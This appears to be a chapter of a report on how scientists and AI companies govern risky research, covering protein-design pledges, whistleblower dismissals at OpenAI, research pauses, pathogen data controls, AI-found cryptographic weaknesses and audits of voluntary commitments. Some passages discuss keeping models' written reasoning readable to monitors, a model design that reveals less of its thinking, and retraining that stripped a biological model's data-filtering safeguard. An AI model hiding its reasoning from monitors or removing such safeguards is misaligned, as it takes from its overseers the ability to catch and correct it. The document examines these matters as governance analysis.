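
### Training and professional societies

There is little evidence that teaching people about ethics improves their conduct. Weitzel and Kirchler cite a trial in which a Dutch bank trained its advisers in ethics and their advice did not improve.

Real scandals may teach people more than general rules. One of the ACM vignettes resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's pollution only when it detected an official test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story was willing to write such software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that teachers could link developers' decisions to well-known cases. However, the students who knew about Volkswagen were not a random group, and people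 who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

A professional society can have more influence if its members need a licence to work. In August 2015 the American Psychological Association voted to bar psychologists from taking part in national security interrogations. Psychologists who broke the association's rules risked discipline from the state boards that license them. By the end of the year, the US military had sharply cut back psychologists' work with detainees at Guantánamo Bay. But a society can also protect the people it should restrain. Earlier that year, an inquiry had found that association officials had worked with the Defense Department to keep the association's rules loose.

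Nobody needs a licence to train an AI model, so a member whom the ACM expels for breaking its code can carry on working. Many developers never join the ACM.

### The protein design commitments

Biologists who use AI to design proteins have tried to govern themselves through a public promise. Their software proposes sequences of amino acids that should fold into a protein with a chosen function, such as attaching to a virus. Researchers have used it to develop a vaccine, but someone could misuse it to design a toxin.

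In 2023 the Institute for Protein Design (IPD) at the University of Washington invited computational biologists, ethicists, publishers and White House officials to discuss the risks of using AI to design proteins. IPD's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* records that over 170 scientists who lead research teams signed voluntary commitments the following year. The commitments include reporting worrying research practices and buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. One signatory is David Baker, who directs the institute and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

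The signatories included team leaders, who can decide where a laboratory orders its DNA and so could keep the promise about ordering. An auditor could check that promise against invoices. The promise to report colleagues is harder to check, because nobody knows how many worrying practices went unreported. The signatories had no plan to enforce either promise.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has since found that few biological AI models have safeguards. Its researchers searched about 34,000 papers and built a database of 1,196 such models released after September 2024. They used a language model to extract most of the details, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. They counted measures such as blocking harmful outputs, restricting access and removing dangerous viruses from the training data.

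| Models | Share with a documented safeguard |
|---|---|
| All 1,196 | 3.2% |
| The 72 most notable | 35% |
| Frontier language models | 95% |
| All the others | 1.4% |

The 1.4 per cent amounts to about 17 models. Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for only 2.5 per cent of the models in the whole database. Even a documented safeguard may not work, as the retraining of Evo 2 showed.

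The figures do not establish whether the signatories broke their word, because Epoch AI did not separate signatories' models from everybody else's, and the 170 team leaders who signed are a small part of a worldwide field. Many of the models are probably harmless enough to need no safeguard. A laboratory could also buy all its DNA from careful suppliers, as it had promised, and still count as having no safeguard. The age of the models is not much of an excuse, because all of them came out after the signing, although work on some had begun earlier.

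A fair test would compare signatories' models with similar models by non-signatories, before and after the signing. Suppose the share of models with a risk assessment rose from 4 to 12 per cent among signatories and from 2 to 7 per cent among non-signatories. Signatories improved by 8 points and non-signatories by 5, so the commitments could account for at most 3 points. Signatories might have improved faster anyway, because cautious people are more likely to sign.

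Such a test would also have to concentrate on riskier tools, such as those that predict how a virus will spread. At the 1.4 per cent rate, we would expect only one or two of every 100 ordinary models released by signatories to have safeguards. Doubling the rate would add only one or two more, which could easily be luck. Epoch AI has withheld the safeguard data from the public version of its database but offers them to researchers with a legitimate interest. It also built an earlier database in 2024 that might supply the "before" figures.

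Experts met again in January 2025. The recommendations from the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* focus on improving the screening of DNA orders so that it still catches AI-designed sequences, assessing the risks and benefits of design tools, and setting up regular meetings between scientists and policymakers. Screening is a sensible priority because a design on a computer cannot hurt anyone until somebody makes the molecule, and a supplier can refuse an order even if the customer has not signed any commitment. Later that year, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that when they used AI to rewrite the sequences of known toxins, some screening software missed many of the rewritten versions until its makers updated it.

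Checking whether the signatories had kept their promises was not among the workshop's three priorities.

### Scientists who work for companies

Universities and institutes produce most biological AI models, but companies build nearly all frontier models. A scientist at one of those companies may know more about its risks than any outsider but has less freedom to act on that knowledge.

Scientists can refuse to do certain work, and refusal is most effective when many people join in. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

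Employees are less free to disclose what they know, because their contracts forbid sharing trade secrets. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff responsible for managing the most severe risks if they report a serious danger to state or federal authorities, or to a manager with the power to investigate. It does not protect employees who take the same concern to an outside research group.

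Scientists who leave a company are not always free to speak about it. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said he had given up his equity in the company so that he could criticise it, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would release most former staff from non-disparagement agreements.

Scarce skills do give employees one strong advantage. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as villains and leave. In the late summer of 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of pacing AI development. Many other people were pressing them at the time, so it is uncertain how much he influenced them.

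Staff do not always use their influence to promote caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, 95 per cent of employees signed a letter demanding his return, and he was reinstated within days.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, and people can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The three had been trying to make it a norm for developers to preserve this ability, which they had called for in a 2025 paper with researchers from several leading companies.

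By August 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot see. The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account, in a report that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni told the Journal that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had written a similar one, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing OpenAI's draft.

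On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, according to Balesni, and asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site.

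OpenAI maintains that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. They added that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved using the messaging app Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

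The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they received no written explanation for their firing. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He believes he was actually fired for warning about losing the ability to monitor AI agents. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

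OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has good reason to protect its designs from rivals who could copy them. But even a justified dismissal can frighten other employees if it comes without a written explanation, because they can't tell what would get them dismissed too. Korbak said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the three dismissed researchers made the same complaint in a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

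Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October asking him to promise that OpenAI would not dismiss employees for sharing safety information, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers also cited a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Protecting employees who raise safety concerns internally does little if managers can ignore those concerns.

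In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its internal systems so that they could audit its safety work (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation (Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That makes it difficult for an employee to raise a concern in confidence. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something (thezvi, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). OpenAI says that the assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

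Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic came closer to this in the autumn, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's and told its own employees to share information with them, except in listed categories. These include model architecture, which Anthropic considers too likely to leak. Anthropic's employees therefore have a better idea of what is allowed, but they could not tell METR about a new architecture that hides a model's reasoning, which is what worried the OpenAI researchers.

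## Agreeing to pause research or withhold results

Following a norm to run a test takes researchers some time, but if they agree to stop work or withhold a result, they may lose the discovery because someone else may make or publish it first. Whether a voluntary promise to hold back can last depends on what each laboratory expects the others to do and what it would gain by breaking its word.

### When a promise to hold back can last

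Suppose that laboratories A and B each choose whether to hold back from a risky line of research or go ahead. In the tables below, which use invented numbers, each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. Game theorists call this case an assurance game:

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes ahead** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by also holding back and only 3 by going ahead, so A has no reason to cheat. The same is true for B, so a promise between them can hold without anyone to enforce it.

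The next table is a prisoner's dilemma. The only change is that the prize for going ahead alone has risen from 3 to 5.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A goes ahead** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by going ahead whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 4 if B holds off, and 2 instead of 0 if B goes ahead. The same is true for B, so both go ahead and get 2, when they could have had 4 by holding off. A promise to hold off doesn't change these payoffs, so neither laboratory should believe the other's promise.

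Detection can turn the dilemma back into an assurance game. Suppose a laboratory that cheats is caught with probability $q$ and loses 2 units of reputation if caught. Cheating on a partner who holds back is then worth $5 - 2q$, which is less than the 4 units from holding back too only if $q$ is above 50 per cent. If the penalty were 10 units, perhaps because it included a fine or prison, any chance of being caught above 10 per cent would be enough.

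The number of laboratories matters even in the assurance game, because A should hold back only if it is confident that the others will. If $p$ is the probability that B holds back, A gains by holding back when $4p > 3p + 2(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed two-thirds. With five other laboratories, any one of which could spoil the agreement, A would need to think each was about 92 per cent likely to hold back ($0.92^5 \approx 0.66$).

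Laboratories that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish a cheat by refusing to hold back in later rounds. The cheat gains 1 unit once and loses 2 in every later round. This deters a company only if it cares about the later rounds, and it may not if it expects the first very powerful AI system to decide who wins the race.

The biologists who paused in 1974 were probably in an assurance game, since few laboratories could do the experiments and they lost little by waiting a few months.

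### Human germline editing

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. It became much easier after 2012, when researchers developed CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. In 2015, Paul Berg helped organise a small meeting on the subject. Blue and Hogan describe it as modelled on Asilomar but with more attention to ethicists.

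The American, British and Chinese science academies hosted a larger summit in Washington that December. David Baltimore, who had also helped to run the 1975 conference, led the organising committee. The committee supported laboratory research on embryos but opposed using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. It called any clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It did not name anyone to decide when these conditions had been met.

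In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable genome editing might be permissible for serious diseases under strict conditions. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, later claimed that his own work met those conditions.

In November 2018, days before a second summit in Hong Kong, *MIT Technology Review* revealed that He Jiankui was trying to create gene-edited babies. He then announced that twin girls had already been born. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5, which most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had a safe way to prevent a father from passing on the virus at conception, so the children faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit.

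Scientists condemned He Jiankui within days. More than 120 Chinese researchers signed a letter against the experiment, and the summit's organisers called it irresponsible and contrary to international norms. Baltimore called it a failure of self-regulation by scientists. He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The court found that the three had forged ethics documents and confirmed that a third edited child had been born.

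The 2015 norm gave scientists a standard that they could apply to He's conduct immediately, and his own profession and country rejected him. It may also have restrained others, since no other scientist is known to have started a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But many researchers were also under legal bans. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies.

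The norm lacked a way to detect breaches. An edited embryo looks like any other in a fertility clinic, and the few outsiders who knew had no obvious place to report it. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected to him in private. For most biologists the likely disgrace outweighed any reward, but He seems to have expected fame, and one such exception was enough to break the agreement.

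Only the state could compel testimony, imprison He Jiankui and bar him from working in reproductive medicine, but Chinese law had not stopped him either. Government rules from 2003 prohibited implanting edited embryos but carried no criminal penalty of their own, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. In 2021, China amended its criminal code to punish the procedure with up to seven years in prison.

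In March 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists asked governments, not only scientists, to pledge to prohibit clinical germline editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The commercial incentive has since grown, as investors have begun to fund companies that study embryo editing. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy associations called for a ten-year moratorium.

### The six-month pause that did not happen

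The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on AI training in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit.

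More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute removed some false signatures from the early list, including one in the name of OpenAI's Sam Altman. None of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed.

No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so his company may have done part of what the letter asked without agreeing to it, but outsiders couldn't check whether it had. Google revealed in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, which it released in December. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July, and it released a model in November.

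The signatories were right that a pause would need to be verifiable and cover everyone. Such a pause might have turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but they had no way to verify it. Nobody could say in advance which systems would be "more powerful than GPT-4", and the signatories could not easily use computing power as a substitute measure because OpenAI had not disclosed how much it had used to train that model. Developers also stood to gain a lot by continuing, since ChatGPT had shown four months earlier how quickly a new model could attract users.

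The AI letter was also timed worse than the biologists' pause, which came before their technique spread. Blue and Hogan point out that the letter came years after the institute's own Asilomar principles, when companies were already selling the technology.

The letter did make the idea of slowing down respectable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in November Britain held the first summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped bring these about, although the success of ChatGPT would have drawn governments' attention anyway. Endorsing a priority required nothing of the companies, and some have since weakened their own pledges to pause.

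### Withholding pathogen data

Scientists can sometimes continue their research but restrict who sees the results. Biologists now propose restricting access to data that someone could use to train an AI model to design dangerous viruses.

Some developers have tried to solve the problem on their own by leaving such data out of training. The developers of ESM3, a model that designs proteins, excluded viral proteins, and Evo 2's developers excluded human viruses. Both models then did worse on tasks involving the missing viruses, according to Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. But other people can put the data back. Researchers trained Evo 2 on 110 harmful human viruses, which gave it a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), who describe this work in *Artificial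 intelligence and biosecurity*, conclude that filtering data is not enough by itself.

Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to control the most dangerous data before any developer can get it. Producing new data on how viruses behave takes expensive laboratories and rare expertise, so an agreement would have to cover far fewer people than one on retraining published models. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary meeting. The proposal sorts data into five levels:

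| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which includes most biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose access the provider manages and logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Users with a confirmed identity |
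| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular project |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural strains | Users who have passed screening beforehand |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already lets researchers study health records in roughly this way.

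These controls would apply only to new data, so they would not have prevented the retraining of Evo 2, which used virus sequences that were already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that to learn the most worrying abilities, a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does as well as its genetic sequence. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive. If such models keep improving, the levels will need to change.

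Many tools are also already public and can no longer be withheld. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

The restrictions also hinder defence, because vaccine developers need to know which variants will evade immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift them for any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when scientists need to share data immediately. This would help with a known virus in an emergency, but the slower work of preparing for the next one would still have to go through the approval process. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that restricting scientific information raises serious practical and legal problems. They want controls to focus on abilities that could help cause a pandemic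 instead of covering every possible misuse.

### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with mathematical results that could help break encryption. Most encryption relies on problems that mathematicians believe are too hard for any attacker to solve. Organisations are slowly replacing older encryption methods with "post-quantum" ones, which are meant to withstand attacks from future quantum computers as well.

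In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The decision to publish both attacks was easy because neither affected a system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the world was still choosing its new encryption methods.

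On 16 November Anthropic privately showed outside cryptographers a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two official post-quantum standards. It published the work on 30 November, together with an assessment by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), 21 cryptographers who serve in a personal capacity. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier methods, which are themselves impractical. The group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards.

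Even two weeks of secrecy proved hard to keep. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on the paper, posted a digital fingerprint of its title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another person used AI models to guess plausible titles until one matched the fingerprint. Rumours that AI had broken encryption were already circulating. A critic quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* blamed everyone who had kept the secret for causing needless panic.

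However, there were good reasons to wait before publishing. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* notes that Anthropic's model took about a week to develop the AES attack in July, but two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it worked. Publishing a mistaken attack could also cause panic.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also withheld more serious findings. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and, the companies wrote, pose no immediate threat to the public. Both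 companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and spies on foreign ones, asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which only small teams working closely with the agency would continue. The companies announced no pause. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

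Withholding results was easier for the companies than stopping the research. A company that published a working attack on the internet would gain little and be widely blamed, so each was content to stay silent if the other did, which makes withholding an assurance game. Stopping the research is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, at least between states, because a government would gain a lot from secretly reading its rivals' messages and outsiders would struggle to detect the research.

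Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, argued for treating pausing research differently from withholding results. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies when a finding threatens systems in use. But she opposes slowing the research itself, since people trust encryption only because experts have tried for decades to break it, and nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers make the same argument.

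Her argument is strong against a pause of several years but weaker against one of several months. If rivals are only slightly behind, a pause would leave defenders ignorant of weaknesses that attackers will soon find. But a short delay can give organisations time to replace vulnerable systems, and nobody can steal an attack that has not been developed. The NSA's narrower request would have allowed some research to continue, so it conflicts less with her position than a complete halt would.

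How long secrecy needs to last depends on how quickly defenders can act. American agencies have until the end of 2030 to start using post-quantum methods to agree encryption keys on their most important systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. If attackers had a 20 per cent chance each year of finding the same weakness independently, the secret would have about an 89 per cent chance of lasting the roughly six months that Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves ($0.8^{0.5}$), but only a 41 per cent chance of lasting four years ($0.8^4$). Speed matters even more because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

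Secrecy also harms defenders, because a bank cannot tell which of its systems to replace first without knowing which mathematics is weak. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, wants AI companies to give academics access to their strongest models and to publish their failed attacks as well. A list of methods that resisted attack would help defenders choose what to trust, and would give attackers little help beyond a few failed approaches to avoid.

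### Who should decide what to withhold?

Companies usually learn of a danger first, but they are poor judges of how much to restrain themselves. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) observe that the industry has often not restricted its own valuable models. After a meeting of more than 100 experts at Asilomar in April 2026, they called for a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which abilities need limits.

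Independent scientists have less to gain, and the cryptographers' review group is a promising example. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, considers the group's assessment the most important part of the November episode. But the group can review only what companies choose to show it, and its published assessment covers the theoretical attack but not the unpublished weaknesses.

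Security agencies have the expertise and can keep secrets, but the NSA has a conflict of interest, because a weakness that endangers Americans could also help it spy on others. In 1981 an academic study group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication, but one member, George Davida, dissented because he thought this would damage open research. In 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had deliberately weakened an official method for generating random numbers, the US standards agency advised people to stop using the method.

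VandeHei reports that the NSA also reviews unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of the caution. But when officials slow research in secret, outsiders can't tell whether they were right, and a company has no clear way to challenge the decision.

For pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a more accountable arrangement. They think leaving the whole process to scientists is "likely inappropriate", because researchers and their funders are not objective enough about the risks. Congress would create an independent board of experts in biology, AI, security, law and ethics, whose rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with public grants. Researchers would be guaranteed a decision by a set date and could appeal to a neutral body. The deadline and the appeal respond to a complaint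 about NIH, whose committees can take months to decide who may see genetic data and whose refusals are hard to challenge.

A similar board for cryptography would need members with security clearances, and it should be separate from the NSA's code-breakers. It could let a company withhold the details of an attack for a fixed period, then require new reasons for each extension. Security researchers already set deadlines for ordinary software flaws, often giving the maker 90 days to fix one before they publish it. Cryptography built on weak mathematics takes much longer to replace and has no single maker, so the deadlines would have to be longer. Meanwhile, two members of the House of Representatives have asked the companies and agencies involved for a classified briefing.

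## Checking whether voluntary commitments are kept

In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety, French President Emmanuel Macron's initiative, and promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Companies that break their promise risk little more than embarrassment, and only if someone checks whether they have kept it.

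### How to audit a promise

An outside auditor should first save a dated copy of the promise, because companies revise their promises. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its frontier safety framework since September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

The auditor then splits the promise into actions that an outsider could observe. A promise to have a shutdown mechanism might become three yes-or-no questions. Has the company described the mechanism? Has an independent team tested it in the past six months? Has the company named the person who may use it? If the promise is vague, the auditor has to decide what it means, and the company can dispute that reading.

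Next, the auditor has to decide whether to accept the company's own statements, press reports, leaks or only what an inspector has seen, and how to score a question on which there is no evidence. It is best to settle these rules before scoring any company, so that the auditor cannot relax them for a favoured one.

Two auditors should score each question separately and then compare their answers. The company should see the draft, since it may know of a document that the auditors missed. Companies could contest their scores in this way in the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which ranks AI developers by how much they disclose. The auditors should then publish each score with the evidence behind it, so that anyone who disagrees can recalculate the result.

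### Why most of the evidence concerns companies

Nearly all audits of AI promises cover company pledges. Nobody has published a similar audit of a norm that scientists wrote for themselves, such as the protein designers' commitments. Signatories of the IDAIS statements mostly call on governments to act, so they have promised little that an auditor could check.

Companies' record on their own pledges is still a useful guide to how they would treat a norm written by scientists, although it probably overstates how well they would comply. Companies choose their pledges, and they tend to choose things they were already doing or did not mind doing. They would be less likely to comply if scientists asked for more, as they might. But scientists could also write a norm that is easier to check than most corporate promises, which might improve compliance. The audits are a much weaker guide to university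 laboratories, which depend on grants and the respect of colleagues and usually have no model to sell.

Frontier safety frameworks are the closest example of a norm that researchers started and companies then adopted. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Anthropic developed the first one with METR in September 2023, and METR published a general proposal later that month. Eight months later, companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish their own frameworks.

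### The 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit so far. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies but set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

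Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. With help from an AI search tool, they looked for documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

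Two people scoring at random, each awarding a point 53 per cent of the time, would agree on about half of the scores ($0.53^2 + 0.47^2 \approx 0.50$), so the researchers' level of agreement was only roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, such as a commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams".

The mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent and Apple last with 13.3 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

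OpenAI's score for that commitment shows how the method works:

| Indicator for model-weight security | What the researchers found for OpenAI | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity practices for model weights | A secure research environment | 1 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | No public evidence | 0 |
| Access to weights limited to staff who need it | An access control protocol | 1 |

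OpenAI therefore scored two out of three, or 66.7 per cent. Anthropic and Microsoft also scored two, and Google and Amazon were the only others to score above zero. If Google and Amazon scored one each, the 16 companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, which gives the 17 per cent average. Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but this cannot be right if 11 companies scored zero and none had full marks, because the other five could have earned at most 10 points, or 20.8 per cent.

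High scores also need careful interpretation. The companies averaged 92.2 per cent for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of them did not make models that generate images or sound, and most of those companies received the points anyway. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that worked against it. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

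The first version of the commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and several signatories were not building such models. This may partly explain why the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which do build them, scored 74.4 per cent on average, while the other ten companies scored 40.7 per cent.

The audit also did not measure what companies were doing before they made the commitments. Every company reported what its models could do, for example, but companies would surely have advertised this without a promise to the White House. A score of 53 per cent therefore estimates how much of the promised behaviour companies documented, not how much of it the promise caused. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment and what they changed because of it.

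### Why silence counts as failure

A zero in this audit means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so in private. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so marking a company down for not publishing evidence may seem unfair, particularly on security, where publishing too much could help a thief.

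Wang and colleagues reply that the companies made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. Each company can also raise its own score by publishing a document. At least one company met each of the three indicators for securing model weights, so companies can disclose something useful about security without revealing their defences. The rule is also needed because, if auditors ignored silence, a company that had done nothing would score best by publishing nothing.

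How much a zero reveals depends on how likely a company that had kept its promise would be to mention it. Suppose that 70 per cent of companies keep a certain promise, and that 40 per cent of those publish evidence. The chance that a silent company has kept its promise is then

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3} \approx 0.58$$

A company's silence has lowered the estimated chance that it kept the promise only from 70 to 58 per cent. But if 95 per cent of the companies that keep the promise publish evidence, that chance falls to about 10 per cent.

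Companies have good reasons both to guard their model weights and to keep quiet about how they do it, so they may well be doing more than they disclose. Paying outsiders to find flaws has to be public to work, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Eight companies scored zero for that commitment, and the average was 34.4 per cent. This result is less well known than the one for model weights, but it is better evidence that companies failed to act.

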